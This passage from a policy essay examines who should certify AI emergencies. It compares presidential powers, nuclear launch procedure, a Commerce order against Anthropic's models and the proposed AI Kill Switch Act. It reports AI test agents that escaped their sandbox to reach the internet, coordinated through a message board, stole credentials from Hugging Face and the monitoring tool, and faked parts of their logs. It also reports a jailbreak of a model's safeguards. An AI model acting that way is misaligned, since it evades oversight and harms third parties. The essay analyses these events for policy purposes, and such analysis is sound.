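A president could also use an emergency to override state law. Three months after declaring the energy emergency, Trump told the attorney general to block state laws that might hold back energy production, and the orders to keep coal plants open went ahead over the objections of several states. An AI emergency might lead to an order like the Campbell order. In the test case, a state court might order the developer to shut down its model on Saturday morning. A president who disliked state regulation of AI could then certify an emergency on the ground that hospitals and banks depend on the model, and order the developer to keep it running. The stated reason would be true, but the agents would stay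 at large. The Defense Production Act would suit this order better than it would suit a shutdown order.

Critics have already accused President Biden of inventing an AI emergency, although he never declared one. In 2023 two staff members of Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, objected in The Hill to his use of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their safety tests. They wrote in *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* that treating AI as an emergency "fabricates a never-ending crisis" and gives the president powers that belong to Congress. Their objection resembles Bacon's complaint about the tariffs, that a lasting policy question is not an emergency, but they did not show that Biden had a hidden motive.

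### A president who will not certify

Presidents can also refuse to certify a real emergency because doing so would embarrass them or harm an industry they favor. Trump's statements make this a serious possibility with AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged developers on September 12, 2026, to slow the pace of new models, Trump said "negative forces" were raising such concerns. When he announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, he said it would ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

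These remarks don't prove that he would ignore a real incident. He was rejecting general warnings and calls to slow down, and nobody was asking him to certify anything. Five days before he announced the Force, he and several technology executives agreed on voluntary standards under which the companies would use independent auditors and try to prevent their tools from hacking other systems. His administration had also taken two models offline in June. But the remarks would make it harder for him to certify an emergency, because he would have to admit that the people he had accused of a hoax were right.

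A president's own interests can change how likely an emergency must be before he certifies it. A disinterested certifier acts when *p*, the probability of a real emergency, is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed emergency. If *M* is nine times *F*, this threshold is 10 percent. If certifying would also embarrass the president, whether or not the emergency is real, he waits until *p* is greater than (*F* + *E*)/(*F* + *M*), where *E* is the harm to him from the embarrassment. When *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, he waits for 50 percent if *E* is 4 and never acts if *E* is 9 or more. A president looking for a pretext has a lower threshold. If he gains *G* from having the powers, whatever the facts, he acts when *p* is greater than (*F* − *G*)/(*F* + *M*). If *G* is larger than *F*, he will certify an emergency that he knows does not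 exist.

A president's refusal to certify an emergency is much harder to study than a false declaration. The declaration is a signed document with stated reasons that critics can compare with the facts, as Kranz did with the definition of energy. A president who refuses signs nothing, and the National Emergencies Act does not require an explanation, so nobody can list every refusal the way the Brennan Center can list every declaration.

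The early weeks of COVID-19 may be the closest example. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, but Trump did not declare a national emergency until March 13. Six days later, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to "play it down" to avoid a panic, though the remark does not show that this was why he waited. The health secretary's declaration made some emergency powers available six weeks before Trump acted, which shows the value of a second certifier. In 2009, the acting health secretary certified the swine flu emergency almost six months before Obama did. No official below the president has a comparable power over AI.

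Trump did not declare an AI emergency after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although he declared an emergency over grid equipment the next month. This does not necessarily mean he refused to declare one over the attack. The attack was over before the public heard of it, so a declaration might have achieved little.

### Are elections and publicity enough?

A defender of the present system could say that politics restrains presidents better than a legal definition would. Voters can remove a president who abuses emergency powers, and the press can expose the abuse. Open abuse was also rare for more than 40 years. Goitein, a strong critic of Trump's declarations, told the Associated Press that it is remarkable "how little abuse there was before".

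The long record of restraint is the strongest part of this argument, but it proves less than it seems to. Presidents never showed that restraint with IEEPA, under which they routinely declared emergencies. Elsewhere, the statute was the same before and after 2019, so the change came from a president's willingness to use it. In Goitein's account, Trump broke with that restraint and Biden then tried a similar move. If the safeguard was a custom, one president could weaken it for the next, and a country that relied on custom alone would depend on the character of whoever held the office during an AI incident.

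Publicity exposed Trump's second-term emergencies over the border, energy and the trade deficit but did not end any of them. He renewed all three in early 2026, and Diamond notes that he gave no new explanation for the energy one. Journalists would find an AI declaration harder to check. Critics of the earlier declarations could use public figures on border crossings, oil exports and wind farms, but in an AI incident the evidence would mostly be a developer's logs and perhaps some classified tests.

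The 2020 election ended Trump's first border emergency, 23 months after it began, when Biden took office. But voters returned Trump to the presidency in 2024, knowing he had declared that emergency in 2019, and he may have taken their votes as approval. In November 2026 his party lost control of both chambers of Congress. Within two weeks, his Energy Department extended the order that keeps the Campbell plant open, even though a court had set aside its earlier orders.

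Elections are an even weaker check on a president who refuses to certify. Voters can punish a president for missing an emergency only after the damage is done, and only if they learn that the president was warned. In the test case, only the developer and a few officials, most of whom work for the president, would know about the 6 pm call.

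## Does the decision need one person who can act in minutes?

The main argument for leaving the decision with one person, despite the risk of pretext, is that a president can certify an emergency at any hour without waiting for anyone. The US president already has sole authority over a far more dangerous decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, and might have less than ten minutes to make it during a missile attack. If AI emergencies move that fast, waiting for a second opinion may do more harm than good, but if they usually take hours or days, a certifier has time to ask for one.

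### How a nuclear launch order works

The president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer, describes the procedure during an apparent attack:

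1. Warning systems pick up a launch, and officers set up an emergency conference call with the president, the defense secretary and senior commanders.
2. The head of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options. The briefing may last as little as 30 seconds.
3. The president asks anyone or no one for advice, then chooses an option, usually from the prepared plans in a briefcase that a military aide carries. The president may have six minutes or less for this.
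4. Officers in the Pentagon war room ask the president for a secret code, which the president carries on a card.
5. If the code matches, the officers send an order straight to the launch crews. As many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision.

The code verifies the president's identity, but not that the attack is real or the order lawful. The defense secretary does not confirm the order. Advisers on the call can try to change the president's mind. But Blair writes that in exercises, and in real alerts over missiles from North Korea and elsewhere, the calls often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

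Officers must refuse an illegal order, but this is a weak safeguard. The order goes directly to the crews, so a general who thought it illegal would almost certainly be too late to stop it.

The procedure is this fast because a missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. An attack might destroy the land-based missiles and the communications needed to order a reply, so a president who wanted to use those missiles would have to decide before the first warheads landed.

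However, the rule that the president decides alone is older than these missiles. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to President Truman, who had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved that order. Truman took control of the weapons in August 1945, and the National Security Council wrote the rule down in 1948, nine years before anyone tested an intercontinental missile. The rule was first meant to keep the decision with an elected civilian.

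That purpose carries over to AI fairly well, but it doesn't require the president to decide alone, because a president who needed a second signature would still be an elected civilian in charge of the generals. Only the shortage of time justifies leaving out the second person, so whether the comparison holds for AI depends on how much time an AI emergency allows.

### Should anyone else have to agree?

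Critics of the rule fear that a president could start a nuclear war without good reason or retaliate against an attack that isn't happening. American warning systems gave several false alarms during the Cold War, and Blair thinks that a president with six minutes to decide, whose officers all expect a launch, could easily order one by mistake. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said the president's sole authority made them uncomfortable. The hearing held by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) was the first on the subject by a foreign relations committee of either chamber in 41 years.

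Two reform proposals have drawn the most attention. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, reintroduced in 2025, would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized their use. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would instead require the defense secretary to certify that the order really came from the president and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do it. This is a narrower task than certifying an emergency, because neither official would have to judge whether the danger was real. The rule would also protect against hackers inserting a false order.

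Opponents reply that delay weakens deterrence. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that enemies must believe the weapons will always work when the president needs them. If Congress might be slow to decide, an enemy could doubt that the United States would respond and try to take advantage. She recommends that officials consult Congress in peacetime and that presidents practice the decision, though she expects politicians to avoid exercises that might embarrass them if the results leaked. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, adds that the present system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years.

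That record is good evidence that the system can deter an attack, but weak evidence about whether a second signature on a first strike would have changed anything, because no president since 1945 has ordered one. Betts and Waxman also answer the objection about delay, since their rule would not apply when the country was under attack. Markey and Lieu make a similar exception for a nuclear attack. Blair sees gaps in both plans, arguing that Congress might be too slow if North Korea were about to launch, and that the attorney general would be a rubber stamp unless lawyers had settled the hard legal questions in advance.

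Both sides accept that one person should decide when missiles are in the air. The reformers want to involve more people only when there is time to consult them. Blair also wants to create more time by scrapping the silo-based missiles, which the president must fire quickly or lose, and relying on submarines, whose crews can wait months for an order.

The argument about deterrence matters less for AI. It depends on an enemy who studies the American procedure for weaknesses. A foreign government considering stealing a model might do that, and so might an AI system working against human control. Gruetzemacher suggests that credible containment plans could deter such a system. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is hard to see how a president able to act faster would have deterred them.

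### The clock in the Hugging Face breach

The breach is the best available test of how much time an AI emergency allows, because two detailed accounts of it exist. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

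OpenAI was running tests in which agents had to break into software. The agents worked on machines with no direct internet access, but they could download programs from a shared server. They found flaws in that server, used it to reach the internet, and left each other messages on it. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Times in the table are in UTC.

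| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff investigate and advise that stopping the test is not required. |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the server. They rebuild it, and tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
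| July 11, 04:38 | Agents get a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files. |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine. |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents suddenly stop, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. |
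| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly. |

About 205 hours passed between the first theft of files from Hugging Face and the moment OpenAI began stopping the tests. Detection took the first 199 hours, or about 97 percent of the time, ending with the alert of July 19, and the decision took the other five and a half. A president who could decide in six minutes could have shortened only those last hours. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but by then the attack was over, and nobody knew which company to give an order to.

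After an earlier alert, staff looked at the evidence on June 27, traced it to a test, and decided within a day to let the test continue, but they misjudged what they had found. The July 5 investigation led to repairs, but the leaders responsible for it did not realize that agents were cooperating through a message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Someone with a lower threshold for stopping the tests, or a better understanding of the agents, might have prevented the attack, but someone who had the same understanding and only decided faster would not have.

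Most of the evidence about July 19 and 20 comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the company's own investigation. If someone at OpenAI suspected the truth before July 19, indecision caused more of the delay than the table suggests.

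Agents also did damage during the five and a half hours on July 19 when OpenAI staff were looking into the alert. They read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of one of the machines that ran the shared server, and created an administrator account for themselves. The agents that had attacked Hugging Face moved at a similar pace, getting from their first command on one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. In both cases a decision within an hour would have been much better than one the next day, but it is hard to find a point at which deciding in six minutes would have been much better than deciding in an hour.

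This was also a fairly mild case. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Agents trying to spread, rather than to cheat on a test, might not have left anyone a week to notice them.

### When is a second opinion worth the wait?

Suppose an official has received an alarming report. The official can order a shutdown now, or wait for a second opinion that will settle whether the emergency is real. All the numbers in this example are invented:

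- If the emergency is real, the agents do $10 million of harm per hour until the shutdown.
- If it is a false alarm, a shutdown costs $2 million per hour. Once officials learn of the mistake, service takes another 12 hours to restore.
- The probability that the emergency is real is 30 percent.

If the second opinion takes *w* hours, waiting for it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 × *w*, or 3*w*, million dollars. Shutting down now has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 × (*w* + 12) million dollars, because a wrongful shutdown lasts until the second opinion arrives and then for another 12 hours. A shutdown in a real emergency costs the same whenever it starts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the second opinion takes two hours, waiting costs $6 million and acting now costs $19.6 million. If it takes a day, waiting costs $72 million and acting now costs $50.4 million. The two costs are equal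 at 10.5 hours, so the official should wait for any opinion that will arrive sooner than that.

In general, if *p* is the probability of a real emergency, *h* the harm per hour of delay, *c* the hourly cost of a wrongful shutdown and *r* the hours needed to restore service, waiting is better when *phw* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*(*w* + *r*). The more likely the emergency, the shorter the wait worth accepting:

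| Probability that the emergency is real | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | Any length |
| 30 percent | 10.5 hours |
| 50 percent | 3 hours |
| 80 percent | 38 minutes |

The time needed to restore service has a large effect on the decision. If officials could undo a shutdown instantly, *r* would be zero, and at 30 percent the official should shut the model down at once, no matter how quickly the second opinion could arrive. Acting first and checking afterward is safer when hospitals can reconnect in minutes.

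The example assumes that the second opinion is always right. A less reliable one justifies a shorter wait. The example also assumes that the opinion can arrive within hours, which depends on the question. METR thinks a full investigation of why agents misbehaved could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A certifier has to answer only the narrower question of whether dangerous agents are loose now. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. That exchange took less than a day and gave strong evidence of who was responsible.

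### When minutes matter

The calculation assumes a steady rate of harm, but agents may spread, so the harm may grow. If the hourly harm starts at $10 million and doubles every hour, the longest wait worth accepting at 30 percent falls from 10.5 hours to about two and a half. If it doubles every ten minutes, the limit is about 47 minutes, which is enough time to phone a second official but not to hold a meeting of experts.

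Stealing a model's weights is different because the harm comes all at once and shutting the model down afterward does not undo it. One terabyte, a plausible size for a large model's weights, takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Suppose the theft would do $1 billion of harm and the second opinion takes two hours. With the other numbers unchanged, the official should act at once if the probability of a real emergency is above about 3 percent.

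These cases are the best argument for one person who can act in minutes, but even a president may be too slow for them. Someone would have to notice the copying, understand it, reach the White House and explain it within the 13 minutes. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Those call for automatic circuit breakers, such as a rule that cuts a connection when too much data leaves a secure system. A lone certifier is most useful when people have time to act but not to confer. In the breach, that window was short or nonexistent.

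### How an AI shutdown differs from a launch

A government can reverse an AI shutdown by restoring the service and compensating a bank for its losses, but nobody can recall a missile. Some effects of a shutdown would still be permanent, since a patient may die while a hospital's system is down. This difference explains why Lieu can consistently ask Congress to vote before a nuclear first strike while his AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports. An AI certifier could therefore act first and get a second opinion afterward, provided the order lapsed quickly if the second official disagreed.

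Evidence of an AI emergency is also more ambiguous than evidence of a missile attack. Radar operators can mistake something harmless for a missile, but they know what a missile is. On June 27 OpenAI's staff saw agents scanning a network during a test of hacking ability, which could easily look like the test working as intended. The agents can also falsify evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 percent of the records examined, making it look as though they had run a different command. The researchers found no large-scale deception but could not rule it out. On July 19 agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A certifier therefore needs some way to check that a report comes from the developer, much as the war room checks the president's code. The second check that Betts and Waxman propose would help, and it might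 take only a few minutes.

Unlike the targets of a missile, private companies can often stop an attack themselves. Hugging Face ended an attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and did so without a government order. OpenAI stopped its own tests six days later. A government certifier matters most when a company can't act, refuses to, or doesn't want to bear the cost of cutting off its customers. A company may also act too late, as OpenAI did.

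In the test case, the official who answers the developer's call at 6 pm on Friday should ask whether the agents are copying weights and whether the number of affected companies is rising, because the answers help show how much time there is. If both answers are no and there is a 30 percent chance of a real emergency, then under the invented numbers above the government has until 4:30 on Saturday morning to get a second opinion. If the harm is doubling every hour, it has until about 8:30 on Friday evening. If the agents are copying weights, the official should ask the developer to cut the connection before the call ends.

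## What happens when a minister or agency head decides?

When the decision can wait a few hours, an official below the president can make the finding. A cabinet secretary or agency head has specialist staff and usually acts under a statute that limits what the official may find and do. The closest real case is the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Nobody declared an emergency, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted as a certifier would. He found that a danger existed, and his finding had immediate legal effect.

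### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work, while Fable 5, the public version, had filters to prevent its use in cyberattacks. The government knew the release was coming. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source said only that officials hadn't objected.

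Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives that second account, tracing the order to the evening of June 11. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also raised concerns that evening or the next morning. By one official's account, the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 pm call, officials cited a "national security threat" without giving details and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter followed early that evening, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 pm.

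The two sides disagree even about the phone calls between them. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claims that the company described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw.

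Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day.

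### The legal basis

Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's confidential letter and published it on June 16. In it he required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg article, which News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

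Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation about products that might serve military intelligence in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

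Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Commerce also treats giving "technology" or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but in 2016 it explained that potential access alone doesn't count. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model.

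The government's best reply is probably to cite distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard essay points out that the same rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that Commerce had sent such letters before, but none this broad.

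No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on June 23 and dropped its case after access returned, as its lawyers' firm notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The process behind the order was as thin as the explanation for it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments all review companies' applications for export licenses. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. His reported answers don't show whether CAISI had tested Amazon's technique before Lutnick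 signed.

On June 18, six days after the models went offline, four House members from both parties put similar questions to Lutnick in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. These are reasonable questions to ask any certifier.

### Was the order a false alarm?

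Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

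Administration officials thought the technique was far more dangerous. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This argument has some force because Fable was essentially Mythos behind a set of filters. A hole in the filters might have given users abilities that no weaker model had, even if Amazon's researchers used it only for something ordinary. Anthropic replies that the hole gave access only to low-risk tasks that its filters blocked as a precaution.

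The dispute was therefore about how much further someone could push the technique, a question independent testers could have examined. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The order was probably a false alarm, though most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, and the officials who defended the order gave little technical detail.

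This false alarm caused fairly little disruption. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that businesses whose software called Fable automatically might still have lost service. An order that shut down all of a company's models would be much more disruptive.

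Officials also justified the order by pointing to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking cited a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A company's willingness to fix a problem does affect how dangerous the problem is, but a certifier who treats disrespect as evidence of danger will tend to find emergencies at companies that argue back.

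The terms on which Lutnick lifted the order gave the government lasting influence over Anthropic. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but the omission matters to every AI company. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary process.

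In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported the government having a shutdown power, provided that it was part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create such a process.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. They argued that the Commerce Department had been forced "to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act, according to the text on Lieu's website, which is dated July 13 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

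The bill covers a company that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system it offers to others, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the means to stop the system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut it down entirely. The companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

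The certifier is the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The finding is that a covered incident "has occurred" outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to discover its flaws. Any of four events qualifies:

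- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaves in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor, and gaining access to its own weights without authorization.

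Only the second event requires anyone to have been harmed, so the secretary could act much earlier than companies would have to report under SB 53. The drawback is a very wide definition of loss of control, with no minimum level of seriousness and examples that don't limit it. If a coding agent deleted a failing test, against instructions, to make a program look finished, it would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, and the secretary could certify a covered incident over an everyday software fault.

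The main restraint is therefore the rule that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". In the coding agent's case, the secretary might be able to justify only suspending one account, while a model copying itself onto outside servers could justify a full shutdown. Once an order arrives, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks that the company has complied, by audit or inspection if necessary.

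However, this test compares an order with the incident and leaves out the harm the order itself might do. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders. In the earlier formula, the secretary has to weigh *M*, the harm from missing an emergency, but not *F*, the harm from a false alarm. A full shutdown could be proportionate to a serious incident and still hurt more hospital patients than the incident would have.

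A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition is denied. This keeps the company from waiting indefinitely, but it also lets the secretary reject a petition without giving a reason. The company separately has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order.

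The secretary must send Congress a report describing the finding, the actions ordered and the company involved. The bill gives Congress no vote and sets no deadline for the report, so it could arrive after the model is back online.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that earned the minimum $500 million a year from its system would make about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. One that earned $20 billion a year would make about $55 million a day and might prefer to pay. But the secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that defied the resulting court order would face much more serious consequences.

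### What the bill leaves out

The secretary could consult CAISI through the Commerce Department, but the bill doesn't require independent confirmation of the facts, a test, a written technical assessment or any particular strength of evidence. Most of the questions in the four House members' letter to Lutnick would be just as hard to answer under the bill, even though Lieu signed the letter.

The orders also have no time limit, so each would last until the secretary lifted it or a court set it aside, much like Lutnick's "until further notice". An automatic expiry would help because a certifier is most likely to be wrong in the first hours, and it would force the secretary to reconsider once there was more evidence.

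The secretary could act only after an incident had occurred. The rival Frontier Act's test of "imminent catastrophic risk" would allow earlier action but depend more on prediction. That bill would at least create a source of outside evidence, since a new Commerce official could license independent organizations to assess AI companies, WLRN reports.

Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to both the Fable episode and the attack on Hugging Face, but its text may not cover either one. In the Fable case, people got around a safeguard, and nobody reported that the model had resisted control or done any harm. The Homeland Security secretary would have to argue that a model answering a forbidden question was pursuing an unintended goal. Even then, Anthropic could reply that Amazon's researchers had found the flaw during structured testing. The secretary might have to fall back on export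 law.

The Hugging Face breach began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and Broadband Breakfast has asked whether the testing exclusion would cover it. The exclusion might protect everything that follows from a structured test, including what the agents do after they escape, or it might end when they leave the test environment. The second reading is more sensible, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill never defines "other structured testing", and a company facing a costly shutdown would argue for the first reading. Congress could fix this with one sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a system gets out of its test environment. A separate problem is that the bill covers companies for technology they offer to others, and OpenAI was testing at least one model it had not released.

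### Supporters and critics

Supporters say the bill gives the government clear authority before a crisis instead of leaving officials to improvise. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast, arguing that customers will trust systems that somebody can stop. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favored a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result supports the capability more clearly than it supports giving the decision to the homeland security secretary, on which the office reports no polling.

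In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government switch would work quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. He also predicts that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety, and that Chinese developers would gain because American law does not bind them. He sees a threat to free speech as well, since AI models are a means of communication. According to the article, Congress abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly for that reason.

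Thierer's doubts about speed are reasonable, since the attack on Hugging Face was over before the government could have known whom to order to stop. But a later attack might last longer, and the bill would still require companies to build a way to stop it. The competition argument is weaker against this bill than it would be against a licensing system, because most companies would never receive an emergency order.

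Misuse is the harder objection to answer. The homeland security secretary has no *removal protection*, meaning the president can dismiss the secretary without having to show one of the causes listed in law. A president who wanted to punish or protect an AI company could therefore tell the secretary what to find. Resigning or refusing would at least cause a scandal, but the next secretary might comply. The bill restrains a president mainly through its definitions, which are loose, and through the appeals court.

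In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. If that fails, he or someone else will have to reintroduce it. His chances should improve then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership.

### Ministers in Britain and China

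Britain has a general law under which a minister could certify an AI emergency. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King makes emergency regulations on the government's advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The Act's definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting the supply of money, communications or health services. The minister must be satisfied that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The Act covers emergencies that are about to happen as well as those under way, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out both imminent danger and a time limit. The British government did not use the 2004 Act even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

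China also leaves the finding to the executive, but divides the job by severity. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents into four grades, and the State Council, China's cabinet, or departments it designates set the standards for each. More serious incidents bring in higher levels of government. An official facing an incident on a Friday night therefore has standards to judge it by, which Lutnick lacked. But officials have a reason to choose a lower grade when an incident may embarrass them.

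### The test case

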